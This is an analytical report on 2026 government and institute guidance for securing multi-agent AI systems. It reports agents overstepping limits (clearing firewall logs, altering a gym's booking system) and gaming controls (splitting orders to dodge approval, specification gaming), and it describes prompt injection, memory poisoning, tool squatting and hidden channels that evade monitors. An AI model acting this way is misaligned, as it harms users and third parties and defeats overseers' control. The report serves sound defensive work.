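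IMDA gives refining a prompt as an example of a minor change, but that classification may be a mistake in a multi-agent system. If someone edits the forecasting agent's prompt so that it reports stock in boxes instead of single items, the forecasts remain correct, but the purchasing agent could order the wrong quantity. A better rule would classify a change by which agents depend on the changed agent's output, and require retesting those agents as well.

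Some failures between agents may appear only over time, so IMDA recommends releasing agents gradually and continuing to monitor them. GovTech, the government's technology agency, first limited coding assistants to its own employees and lower-risk systems, and did not allow connections to outside tools through MCP. It used that period to prepare central logging and other controls for a wider release.

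For monitoring, IMDA advises organisations to set alert thresholds, decide in advance how to respond to each kind of alert, and make sure nobody can delete the records of a failure. If a human approver is unreachable, the system should refuse the action. The framework also suggests that agents monitor other agents. This helps handle the volume of activity, but the monitoring agent reads much of the same text as the agents it watches, so instructions hidden in that text may mislead it too. Its alerts should supplement fixed thresholds rather than replace them.

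IMDA's monitoring advice is slightly inconsistent. IMDA recommends logging interactions between agents to help find the cause of a failure, but its examples of what to monitor are exchanges between users and agents, calls from agents to tools, and the model's reasoning. A company that monitored only those might see the support agent and the payment tool behaving normally and miss the message between two agents that caused the wrong payment.

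### Which risks have a matching control

The controls match some of the named risks much better than others.

| Risk | Closest control in version 1.5 | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sprawl | Central register of identities and permissions | Agents that employees start under their own accounts |
| Miscoordination | Structured messages and joint tests | Whether the agents share one interpretation of the task |
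| Conflict | Joint tests | Which agent should prevail |
| Collusion | None specific to it | How to detect or prevent it between companies |
| Emergent behaviour | Joint tests, gradual release and monitoring | How much testing is enough |

Joint tests can reveal a conflict but not resolve it. The retailer's simplest solution is to build the refund threshold into the refund tool, so the support agent cannot promise more than the revenue-protection agent would allow. This follows from IMDA's preference for limits enforced by software, although the framework does not apply that preference to conflicts between agents. When goals are harder to express as a number, a person has to decide which matters more.

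Collusion is the clearest gap. The agents in IMDA's example belong to different companies, which cannot easily test them together and might break competition law by discussing their pricing. One company could still compare its prices with its costs and have a person review unexplained increases. It could also stop its agent from reading competitors' prices, but that would make the agent worse at its job. Regulators may be better able to address collusion, since they can collect data from every seller in a market.

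### OpenClaw and the cost of splitting work

IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), dated 14 May, applies the framework to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people instruct through chat applications such as WhatsApp and Slack. OpenClaw can read local files, remember earlier work and install "skills", reusable files of instructions that often come from strangers. By default, it inherits all the access rights of the user account that installed it. By late April, one public database listed more than 400 known vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, including over 100 of high severity and over 10 critical.

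IMDA advises against creating one "all-powerful" OpenClaw agent and recommends several with narrow roles, such as one for scheduling and another for coding. This division applies the principle of least privilege, so an attacker who takes over the scheduling agent cannot directly change the code.

According to the same case study, interactions between several agents can produce complex behaviour. If the owner wants the scheduling agent to book a software release once the coding agent has finished, the two agents need to communicate. Hidden instructions in a calendar invitation could then reach the coding agent through the scheduling agent. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from three with three agents to 15 with six. Each extra agent also needs its own identity, credentials and updates, which adds to agent sprawl.

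Separate agents also need separate access, because if they all run under the owner's usual account, they have the same rights and only their instructions separate their roles. IMDA advises owners to give agents dedicated credentials and accounts with the fewest possible privileges. It also recommends placing the off switch, the logs and the rules for outside connections where the agent cannot change them. In a system with several agents, no agent should be able to change another's safeguards either.

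Shared memory can undo the separation too. IMDA describes an attacker who plants two instructions at different times. The first is to gather financial data in one place for efficiency, and the second is to export any such collection to an external backup. Each looks reasonable, but following both leaks the data. If two agents share a memory, each could carry out one of the instructions, and monitoring either agent alone might reveal nothing unusual.

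The technology company Stability Solutions uses a more elaborate split. It runs 26 AI agents, and its internal ones have wide access to company information. Howard, the agent it built to talk to outsiders, has a separate memory, and employees check outsiders' messages before Howard receives them. But the internal agents select the information that goes into Howard's memory, so protecting trade secrets depends partly on how well they choose. A fixed list of approved documents would be more dependable.

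Splitting work among agents is most useful when their tasks rarely depend on each other, as with scheduling and coding. If the agents have to exchange information constantly, the owner gains less from separating them and has more connections to secure.

### Governance advice and security advice

Governance advice helps managers decide whether to use an agent, who answers for it and how much remaining risk to accept, while security advice helps system owners and engineers work out how an attacker could get in and how to stop them. The software company Dayos's use of an agent for internal IT requests illustrates the difference. Dayos scored each type of request by how serious a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent now handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for another 30%, and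 does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

That is a sensible governance decision, but the agent reads each request to determine how urgent and complex it is, so an attacker might word a request for new permissions to look like a routine password reset. Managers could approve the three categories without noticing this risk. An engineer tracing untrusted text through the system would probably find it, because the text influences which category the agent chooses.

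IMDA refers readers to an addendum from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore for threat modelling (working out the specific steps an attacker might take) and taint tracing. It also recommends the addendum and a separate GovTech framework for a fuller list of controls.

The two kinds of advice overlap. IMDA's OpenClaw case study includes detailed advice on credentials and network connections. The Cyber Security Agency published its own advisory on OpenClaw two weeks later, on 28 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyber Security Agency published advisory on cybersecurity risks of OpenClaw*.

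The framework's references to the addendum are also out of date. IMDA last updated the framework on 5 June 2026, twelve days before the Cyber Security Agency released version 1.0 of the addendum, and the framework still links to the October 2025 draft. That draft lacks the later text on detecting tainted flows, so readers need to find version 1.0 separately.

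## The joint Five Eyes guidance on careful adoption of agentic AI

Both Singapore documents mainly explain how to deploy agents with suitable safeguards. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), is more cautious. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

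The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the guidance with five other agencies: the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May 2026. The NSA (2026) dated its own announcement 30 April.

The guidance is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large organisations. Each group of recommendations names the developers, vendors or operators it concerns most. A hospital that buys an agent is an operator, but it can use the advice to developers as a list of questions for its supplier. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) counts more than 100 recommendations in the 30-page guidance. The law firms Mayer Brown and Crowell & Moring both think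 this voluntary advice may influence what regulators come to expect.

### Five categories of risk

The agencies sort the risks into privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. They illustrate each category with a short hypothetical scenario, and agents interact in every scenario except the one about behaviour.

In the privilege scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents gradually come to trust the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges, which are enough to change contracts and approve payments. The logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work, so nobody notices for some time.

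This category also includes stolen identities. Attackers can more easily steal an agent's secret key if the organisation never changes it, protects it poorly or shares it among several agents. Sharing keys is especially harmful in a multi-agent system, because one stolen key lets an attacker pose as any of the agents that use it, and investigators cannot tell from the key which agent acted.

In the design scenario, a customer-support agent looks up account information. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and the system keeps relying on permission decisions made at start-up. An attacker who compromises the component can use sensitive account functions, then move to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. To address these weaknesses, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore recommends segmentation and checking permissions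 on every request.

The behaviour section's example is an agent that installs software updates and can write to almost any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, even though the insider is outside the privileged IT group. Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. An agent told to maximise a server's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. Researchers call this specification gaming, where a system meets its literal goal in a way its designers did not want. The section includes little about interactions between agents beyond a warning that they can lead to instability or risky outcomes.

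Accountability is hard to assign when a planning agent, a retrieval agent and an execution agent jointly approve a payment that turns out to be wrong. Each agent handled only part of the task, and the logs are scattered. Agents may also create sub-agents or pass work along chains that operators cannot fully see. Investigators can't rely on rerunning the task to find the cause, because agents may act differently given the same prompt.

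### Structural risks

Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. In the agencies' scenario, planning, retrieval and execution agents delegate tasks and choose tools without strong checks. A small flaw in the orchestration makes them replan repeatedly and pass each other unclear subtasks, until the extra messages and tool calls strain the system and parts of it fail. Agents then invent outputs, which other agents accept as true. One agent selects a malicious or misconfigured tool, which returns harmful instructions that compromise another agent. The compromised agent spreads false information and gains access to sensitive documents.

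The scenario combines many failures, and the agencies do not estimate how likely such a sequence is. It does show how an ordinary fault can expose a system to attack. An engineer who investigated only the malicious tool would miss the orchestration flaw that weakened the system.

The recommendations cover the early parts of this sequence better than the end. Rate limits can interrupt long-running tasks, checks against several sources can catch invented facts, and an approved list of tools can exclude the malicious one. The agencies recommend "strict boundaries and operational controls" on handoffs to limit the spread from one agent to another, but do not specify what the receiving agent should check. They also recommend validating all inputs to agents, which in principle includes messages from other agents, but an engineer could easily apply that advice only to users' requests and outside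 documents.

A passage on "rogue agents" describes how one compromised agent can cause a cascading failure. An attacker might gain control of that agent by stealing its credentials, tampering with its supply chain or poisoning the messages it receives. The agent can then spread false information, exploit the trust of other agents, manipulate a vote among them or communicate through hidden channels. For instance, two agents could pass information through the names of files in a shared folder, where a monitor that reads only their messages would miss it. The agencies warn that malicious plans can pass directly from agent to agent, which makes the attack hard to trace and contain.

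Attackers can also use "squatting", where they publish a tool or agent whose name matches or resembles a legitimate one and wait for an agent to use it. The agencies add that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and they recommend a standard format for descriptions that excludes persuasive language. The same problem could affect the cards that agents publish under the Agent2Agent Protocol. A signature on a card can show who wrote the description, but not whether the description is accurate.

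An attacker may also read, alter or forge messages in transit between agents, or replay genuine ones by sending them again. Replaying an order to pay an invoice, for example, could cause a second payment. The appendix therefore calls for checks on integrity (nobody has changed the message) and freshness (it isn't an old message sent again).

### The recommendations, sorted by what they protect

Most of the recommendations would apply to an agent working alone. The table separates the main ones from those that apply only to systems with at least two agents.

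| Stage | For any agent | For interacting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Clear priority among instructions, human control points, least privilege | Mutual authentication, controls on handoffs, separate agents for different functions |
| Development | Input checks, approved tools, the ability to return to an earlier version | Joint attack tests, a unified log of exchanges, limits on delegation, agreement among agents before riskier actions |
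| Deployment | Gradual release, safe defaults, explicit prohibitions | A second agent that checks new tasks against policy, separate domains for high-risk agents |
| Operation | Monitoring, short-lived credentials, human approval of high-impact actions | Redundant agents that check each other's outputs, trust scores |

The guidance puts some of its most useful advice on interacting agents under the heading on third-party components. This advice covers limits on delegation, separation of roles and rules for agreement among agents. A company that builds all its own agents might skip that part, although the advice also applies to its system.

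### Identity and authentication

The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity, with unique keys or certificates. A trusted registry should link every identity to an authorised role, and the system should refuse access to any agent or key missing from the registry. Operators should periodically compare the registry with the agents that are running.

Sub-agents make this harder because a daily comparison will probably miss one that runs for three minutes. The system will refuse a sub-agent's requests if its key is unregistered, but if it uses its parent's key, the registry will show only the parent. The agencies recommend narrowing privileges for each subtask and withdrawing them when the work ends, but give no procedure for registering a new agent or shutting it down. An operator could solve this problem by having a separate service create every sub-agent, issue its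 key and set an expiry time.

The agencies specify mutual Transport Layer Security (TLS) for communication between agents, which is more precise than the Singapore addendum's request for authentication. With mutual TLS, both sides present a certificate and prove they hold the matching secret key before they exchange data, whereas in ordinary web encryption only the website proves its identity to the browser.

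The agencies mistakenly write that this ensures non-repudiation, meaning that a sender cannot later deny having sent a message. TLS protects messages with keys that both sides share, so a stored message does not prove to a third party which side wrote it. Proving that requires the sender to sign each message with a key that nobody else holds. The agencies do recommend signed commands in their advice on operating agents, and an organisation that wants reliable evidence should follow that advice as well.

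An agent should present fresh cryptographic proof of its identity before every privileged call, and a central service should decide whether to allow the request. This makes a stolen record of an old request much less useful and lets an operator withdraw an agent's rights in one place, but it also makes every agent depend on the central service. If the service fails, the agents should stop, in line with the agencies' advice on safe defaults, but a hospital or power company would then need people who can take over the work.

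The guidance also recommends attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running the expected code. This can reveal that an attacker has replaced the agent's software. It does not detect prompt injection, because the injected text changes what the agent does without changing its code. A manipulated agent could still pass attestation, present a valid certificate and sign a harmful command.

The agencies also suggest trust scores that fall when an agent behaves abnormally, but they provide no formula. An attacker could behave normally until the score is high enough for a valuable action, so a good score should not replace the permission check.

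### Delegation and approval

The main rule on delegation forbids agents from changing their own privileges or initiating "unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant ...". The agencies probably mean that every delegation needs approval, an expiry time and a record, although the literal wording would let an agent delegate without approval if it set a timer and kept a record.

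A grant chain records who gave authority to whom. Suppose a manager lets an orchestrator read sales records for a day, and the orchestrator lets a research agent read the records for one region for an hour. The database can check that each grant is no broader and lasts no longer than the one before it, and refuse the research agent's request for another region. This check doesn't settle who approves the delegation. Control 2.7 of the Singapore addendum complements it by requiring the designers to authorise the delegation in a predefined workflow.

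The agencies also recommend dividing duties among roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". They do not define the roles, but the names suggest that a reader handles information and an actuator carries out actions. An attacker who manipulated a reader would have to get past another agent to cause damage. The division helps only if the actuator does not automatically act on the reader's conclusions.

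The joint guidance recommends that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that actions with high stakes require human approval as well as agreement among the agents. This rule is clearer than the one in the Singapore addendum, which recommends agreement without stating when to require it. Organisations still have to decide what counts as moderate stakes and how many agents must agree. They also need to consider the warning that rogue agents can manipulate the agreement itself.

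Under the guidance, people should review actions where an error would do serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. The designers or operators, not the agents, must decide which actions need approval. This rule is valuable for a system with an orchestrator, which could otherwise avoid human review by labeling a task "moderate". The IT agent at Dayos comes close to breaking the rule because it judges the urgency and complexity of each request itself.

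### Isolation and logging

The agencies recommend segmentation to limit how far a failure can spread, with high-risk agents in separate domains. In the design scenario, this could have kept the attacker away from the billing and refunds agents. Systems should also have safe defaults, so that an agent stops and asks a person when it is uncertain. They should also have a way to return to a version known to work.

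Agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete logs. Under these rules, the agent that cleaned up the firewall logs could not have done so. Software outside the agents must therefore record their work. It could sit on the connection between two agents and copy each message.

The developer of a multi-agent system should provide a unified log of all exchanges between agents. Operators should monitor inputs, outputs and internal processes, including the tools agents use and changes to memory and privileges. They should also use several independent monitoring systems to compare the agents' reports with the system's logs. If an agent reports that it checked a supplier's bank details, for example, the log should contain a request to the supplier database.

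Logging agent activity produces a lot of data. The agencies acknowledge that agent logs are often repetitive and poorly structured. They recommend "storage-efficient" logging but don't explain what an operator can safely discard. In a multi-agent system, the operator should at least keep the sender, receiver, time, task number and authority for each handoff.

### Testing and system-theoretic analysis

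Most of the testing advice concerns single agents. For connected agents, the guidance recommends testing them with and without other agents present, and running joint attack exercises or chaos tests. In a chaos test, engineers deliberately break part of a working system to see how the rest responds. For instance, they might delay the retrieval agent's answer by ten minutes and check whether the execution agent waits, stops or invents the missing information.

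The agencies also recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering. It treats an accident as a failure to control the whole system, which can happen even when every component works as designed. This makes it well suited to analyzing failures that arise from interactions between agents.

For the support, billing and refund agents, STPA would begin with the losses to prevent, such as a refund to a thief. The analyst would then diagram which agents and people instruct which parts of the system. For each instruction, the analyst would ask what would happen if it never came, came when it should not, came at the wrong time, stopped too soon or lasted too long. For example, a refund order that would be harmless after an identity check is dangerous before it. Finally, the analyst would work out how the order could come early, perhaps because the system reused an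 old approval or an attacker delayed the check.

A security extension, STPA-Sec, applies the method to deliberate attacks. A related method, Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), is for investigating incidents after they happen. In the procurement scenario, investigators using CAST would ask how the attacker compromised the tool, but also why the other agents trusted the procurement agent and why nobody reviewed its permissions.

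The agencies give no worked example for agents and refer readers to materials from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. This is a serious practical limit, because a company without safety engineers would have to learn the method first. Such a company could start by drawing only the diagram of instructions, which is likely to reveal some unsafe connections.

### The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks

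The agencies advise organisations to limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to consider whether they need an agent at all, since they could simplify or eliminate a repetitive process instead. Organisations that adopt agents should start with small, clearly defined tasks. They should put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

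The agencies have good reason for this caution. They warn that current tests only partly reproduce real conditions and that small changes in wording can affect the results. Agents may also behave differently during evaluation. An organisation therefore cannot reliably measure how often its agents will fail, but it can limit the damage from failures. An agent that makes one mistake in 1,000 tasks and handles 500 tasks a day will make a mistake about every two days. That may be acceptable for an agent that sorts meeting notes, since someone can correct the error, but not for one that switches power lines.

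One objection is that agents already do more serious work. The guidance opens by noting that they increasingly support mission-critical capabilities in critical infrastructure and defence. An electricity company that already relies on agents may not be able to switch them off without disrupting its service.

The agencies recommend controls for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if everyone kept agents to low-risk tasks, and they advise operators to reduce an agent's autonomy and access when it fails. But they do not explain how to withdraw an agent from critical work, or whether strong enough controls can justify leaving it there. The electricity company could reasonably let its agent keep recommending changes while engineers carry them out, which would preserve some of the benefit and remove the agent's power to act on the grid.

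Mayer Brown suggests that companies weigh the recommendations against business priorities, the pace of innovation and their own tolerance for risk. That is realistic advice for a voluntary document, but it allows a company to accept risks that fall mostly on other people, such as a water utility's customers, who have no say in how much risk the utility tolerates.

The rule is also hard to apply because the agencies do not define "low-risk", though they do recommend rating each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and whether anyone can reverse it. Rating agents one at a time would be misleading. In the agencies' own privilege scenario, the attacker starts with a low-risk tool and ends up approving payments. The law firm Reed Smith similarly points out that a compromised agent with few permissions could affect a more privileged agent that receives its output. It would be safer to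 rate each agent by the most serious action its output can influence. An agent that only summarises invoices would then be high-risk if another agent pays them automatically.

### The gym-booking incident

An incident in August 2026 showed that even an everyday task may not be low-risk. ABC News reported on 10 August that someone's AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not undo it.

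The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the incident as an example of specification gaming. It advised people to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to review their actions, especially those that might affect other users or services. It also warned businesses with online services that agents might find and exploit weaknesses quickly and on a large scale.

Most people would consider booking a gym class low-risk. The harm depended on what the booking system allowed the agent to do, which a user could hardly have known. The gym was in a better position to prevent the harm, by checking on its own servers that each customer could change only their own bookings.

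The directorate's note is about a single agent and has no advice specific to multi-agent systems, but a similar incident could easily involve several agents. If the other customer had also used an agent, it might have tried to restore the lost place, and the two agents could have kept undoing each other's changes. No single organisation or supplier would control both agents, so the booking system would have to enforce the limits.

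### What the agencies have published since May

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) summarised the joint guidance in *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026), which New Business reprinted. According to the summary, an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. The summary also tells organisations to decide before deployment who can stop an agent, and to make sure that person has the power and incentive to do so.

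On 20 August, the NCSC published more practical advice, which it calls interim while it works on formal guidance. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, notes that the advice followed an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC recommends always running agents in a sandbox, a contained environment that controls what they can reach.

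*NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) sets out the NCSC's four levels of network restriction. At level 1, an agent has unrestricted internet access. At level 2, it can reach only approved destinations, and at level 3, only the service that runs its model. At level 4, the model runs inside the sandbox and the agent has no outside access. These levels are easier to apply than a general request for isolation because an operator can determine which one an agent is on. Heaton adds that even an agent with read-only access can leak private information if it also reads outside content and can make outside connections.

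Several of these measures would help with multi-agent systems, though they mainly concern the environment around an agent. The NCSC suggests that a proxy, a program between the agent and a service, could add the credentials to each request. The agent would never see the credentials, so it could not pass them to another agent. The NCSC also warns that an agent may lose important constraints when it compresses its context during a long task. The same could happen when an orchestrator summarises a task for a sub-agent, so the system should send essential constraints separately.

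The NCSC's advice on stopping agents goes further than the joint guidance. Operators may need to cut an agent's network access and its connection to the model, as well as stop its process. If the agent has created sub-agents, they may keep running after it stops. Cutting the shared connection to the model would prevent all of them from planning further steps, although a tool might still finish an action it had already started. The NCSC also encourages organisations to label their agents' outgoing communications so that outsiders can trace them, which would help a company that receives unexpected requests from someone else's agent.

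Other publications cover related problems. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses* covers the software around a model that turns it into an agent. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October, CISA and the NSA joined NIST in listing ten voluntary practices for incidents with rogue agents, from preparation to recovery and reporting. CISA's alert of 30 November is about attackers who use agents. These tools let attackers work faster and at greater scale but do not change their basic techniques or the weaknesses they target, according to *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026).

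The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), released on 20 May, makes the clearest advance in guidance on messages between agents. The NSA warns of implicit trust in systems that use MCP, where one agent assumes that another's output is valid and may follow instructions hidden in it. It recommends treating every output as untrusted input to the next step, even when it comes from a component that has already passed a review. This fills much of the gap that the joint guidance leaves on handoffs.

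The NSA also recommends logging and inspecting each tool's output before passing it on. It says systems should check that inputs have the expected form and suit the context, and should block or restrict forwarding data whose source is unclear. For sensitive messages, it recommends a signature inside the message, an expiry time and protection against replay. Such a signature protects messages that pass through an intermediary, as does the message authentication in the Singapore addendum.

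One of the NSA's examples shows why reviewing a tool only at installation is not enough. Researchers connected an MCP client to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server presented a harmless tool description at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use. The new description caused the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages, even though the two servers were not directly connected.

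The NSA's advice to scan outputs for disallowed keywords has the same weakness as the Singapore addendum's word filter, and the NSA warns that security proxies designed for MCP are still immature. The NSA's sheet predates the July 2026 version of MCP, so developers should check its criticisms of sessions and access control against the version they use. Its advice not to trust another agent's output still applies to any version.

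## The Australian government's report on risks and controls for multi-agent systems

The Five Eyes guidance is mainly for organisations that can configure and monitor their own agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* also covers what an organisation can do when other agents belong to partners, customers or strangers. Reid and colleagues of the Gradient Institute wrote it with funding from Australia's industry department, and the Australian AI Safety Institute released it on 10 August 2026, according to the National AI Centre. It therefore comes from outside the Australian Signals Directorate, the cybersecurity agency behind the joint Five Eyes guidance. The report refers readers to that guidance for advice on securing a single agent.

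The report is an analytical framework rather than a set of instructions. It covers many failures that involve no attacker, and an organisation can use it to work out how its agents might fail together, which controls could help and who can apply them.

Reid and colleagues trace each failure from its causes to its consequences. In one example, a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in ordinary sentences that leave out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport.

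In the framework, the free-text message is a risk factor, a condition that makes failure more likely. A prevention control acts before the failure. Here, the chatbot could fill in a form with set fields, known as a structured handoff, and the booking agent would ask for the airport if that field were empty. A recovery control, such as a cancellation window, limits the damage afterwards.

### Six ways that agents in one organisation can fail together

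The framework builds on a report that Reid and colleagues published on 29 July 2025. IMDA also drew on that report for its own framework. The report covers only agents that one organisation controls. It describes six failure modes and illustrates each with a hypothetical case.

In a cascading reliability failure, one agent makes a mistake and others build on it. For example, the forecasting agent misread a sales chart, and the procurement agent then ordered ten times too much material.

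Communication failures can occur even when every message is accurate. For example, during a power cut, an agent that manages the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. The agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean the substation is fixed and tells residents to use power normally. They all switch on their appliances, which overloads the substation and causes a worse blackout.

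Monoculture collapse happens when agents share a weakness because they use the same or similar models. A bank might use five agents built on one model to check transactions for fraud. If fraudsters find a pattern of wording that the model misclassifies, all five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree.

Conformity bias also produces false agreement, but it develops while the agents are talking. In a panel of agents planning a product launch, one argues early for social media advertising. The others agree and drop trade shows and business partnerships, which would have suited the product better. Hiding the agents' first answers from each other would help against conformity, but not at the bank, where the agents would make the same mistake separately.

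An agent with a deficient theory of mind has a poor understanding of what other agents know or will do. For example, a retailer's forecasting agent predicts a 300% surge in demand for retro games consoles. The inventory agent assumes prices will stay the same and places huge orders, while the pricing agent raises prices by 250%. Customers stop buying just as the consoles arrive.

The last failure mode, mixed motives, arises when agents have conflicting goals. For example, one agent must keep products in stock and another must keep spending down. The second starts requiring the chief financial officer's approval for orders above $10,000, so the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. This matters for security because an agent evades a financial control with no attacker involved. A company could prevent it by applying the threshold to the total it orders from a supplier each month.

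### Why safe agents can form an unsafe system

When the Department of Industry, Science and Resources announced the 2025 report, Tiberio Caetano, Gradient's chief scientist, said that "a collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents."

A test shows how an agent behaves under certain conditions, but other agents change those conditions. The retailer's inventory agent would pass a test with constant prices, because its order is a mistake only when the pricing agent raises prices.

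Shared weaknesses, like those of the bank's five agents, also make it less useful to have several agents check the same thing. Using different models helps less than one might expect. Reid and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues, who studied more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

The 2025 report therefore recommends testing the connected system. For the manufacturer, testers could insert the misread sales figure on purpose, add up the cost of the orders that follow, and time how long a manager takes to trace the problem to its source. For the retailer, they could have each agent predict what the others will do next and compare the predictions with what happens.

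Because a simulation will still differ from real use, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying its failure rate by a safety factor. If agents fail in 1% of simulated runs and the company chooses a factor of five, it should expect failures in about 5% of real runs. They advise a larger factor for a less realistic simulation but do not explain how to calculate it. The method also gives no useful estimate when a simulation produces no failures, because zero multiplied by any factor is zero.

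Much of the 2025 report is about validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to and predicts what will happen in practice. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025), a web page introducing the report, attributes the six failure modes to a lack of validity. This is a mistake, because poor tests can hide the conflict between the retailer's agents but do not cause it.

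### Sorting systems by who governs the agents

The 2026 report classifies multi-agent systems by how much governance their agents share. With singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents. With federated governance, several organisations run agents under rules they have all accepted. In open environments, the agents have no common authority.

A company can move between these settings without noticing. Suppose it builds a customer-service agent for human customers, and some of them start using AI browsers to contact that agent. The agent is now dealing with other agents that the company doesn't control and may never have tested it with. Reid and colleagues note that asking customers to disclose their agents would not solve this, because nobody can enforce the request.

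A procurement agent that buys servers for a company shows what changes from one setting to the next.

### Inside one company

At first, the procurement agent deals only with the company's other agents. An IT agent requests equipment, a finance agent checks the budget, and a warehouse agent reports what is in stock. The main risks are misunderstandings, errors that spread, and data that reaches the wrong agent.

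The company can apply every control itself. It can require structured handoffs and check an agent's authority before each purchase. To protect confidential data, it can give the agents placeholders such as "customer ID" and have a separate program insert the real values only where the recipient is allowed to see them. It can pass an orchestrator's shutdown signal to every sub-agent and set a time limit on each one in case the signal fails.

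Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for human reviewers and slowing the agents down when their requests exceed it. If the agents submit 600 purchases a day and one employee has eight hours to review them, each purchase gets 48 seconds. They also suggest slipping known errors into the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. This test is useful because approval records alone cannot show whether anyone read the requests.

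Agents that share files can come to treat false information as fact. This happened in mid-2025 to four agents organising an event in AI Village, a public experiment by AI Digest. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a name that suggested it held the list, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days looking for the contacts, although people repeatedly told them there were none.

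Reid and colleagues recommend recording who created each shared file and what evidence it was based on, which would have exposed the empty file. They also recommend using models from different companies, but acknowledge that AI Village already did this and the error spread anyway.

### With partners under shared rules

The company then connects its procurement agent to an online marketplace where suppliers have their own agents. The company controls only its own agent, so some controls now have to come from the marketplace's terms, which bind the participants, and others from the marketplace's technical systems, which carry the messages and record the deals.

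Reid and colleagues describe a purchase that goes wrong in this setting. A buyer authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 and realises, during several days of negotiation, that the limit should have been $10,000. Someone corrects the limit in the company's access system, but the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

Inside the company, a manager could cancel such an order, but here the supplier may already have shipped the servers. The buyer can reduce the risk by having its agent check its authority again just before committing. The marketplace can require both agents to confirm the terms in a set format and can allow a cooling-off period before the deal becomes final. If those measures fail, the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

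Structured handoffs also become less reliable, since two companies can use the same field to mean different things. A buyer might read "deadline" as the day the servers arrive, while a supplier reads it as the day they leave the warehouse. The marketplace's software can check that the field contains a date, but the companies have to agree on what that date means.

Participants must be able to combine their logs to investigate a failure. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared identity system and a log that reveals tampering, with each organisation signing the record of its own agents' actions.

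The buyer also can't test the whole system alone, because it has no access to the suppliers' agents. The marketplace could provide a shared test environment and make participation compulsory. Otherwise the buyer would have to build simulated supplier agents, which would behave only as the buyer expects.

The marketplace needs to address some problems because the participants have little reason to. If suppliers' pricing agents learn to keep prices high, the suppliers profit at the buyers' expense. Each supplier could monitor its agent's reasoning for signs of collusion, but it would lose money by acting on what it found. Reid and colleagues therefore want the marketplace to require this monitoring, watch for matching price rises across all sellers, and suspend the agents involved. But matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because a shortage of memory chips would also lead every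 server seller to raise prices at once.

An agent can also leave the marketplace's protection without its owner's approval. A supplier's agent might ask the procurement agent to continue the negotiation at another web address. The security company Zenity Labs demonstrated a similar attack, using prompt injection to make an OpenClaw assistant set up a new Telegram connection and take messages through it from a bot the researchers controlled. The procurement agent's owner can prevent this by leting the agent connect only to approved services and treating any address a supplier sends only as text.

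### Among strangers on the open internet

Finally, the company lets the agent look for servers anywhere on the web. It may now deal with a seller whose owner it can't identify, and it has no marketplace to turn to if the deal goes wrong.

Reid and colleagues see two options for the company. It can restrict the agent tightly, for example by letting it collect prices and request quotes but not spend money or read internal files. This is more dependable but gives up much of the benefit of having an agent. Or it can give the agent broad powers and have it deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards, using public systems to check their identity and reputation. Reid and colleagues call this second arrangement polycentric governance because it has several independent authorities instead of one.

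Those public systems are largely immature, and attackers can target them. In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities and uses them to vouch for each other. A fraudulent seller of servers could register 50 fake buyers, have each leave a good review, and appear popular. Linking every agent to a verified person would expose the fraud. The strictest version of this, which allows each person only one root credential, would be hard to provide on a large scale.

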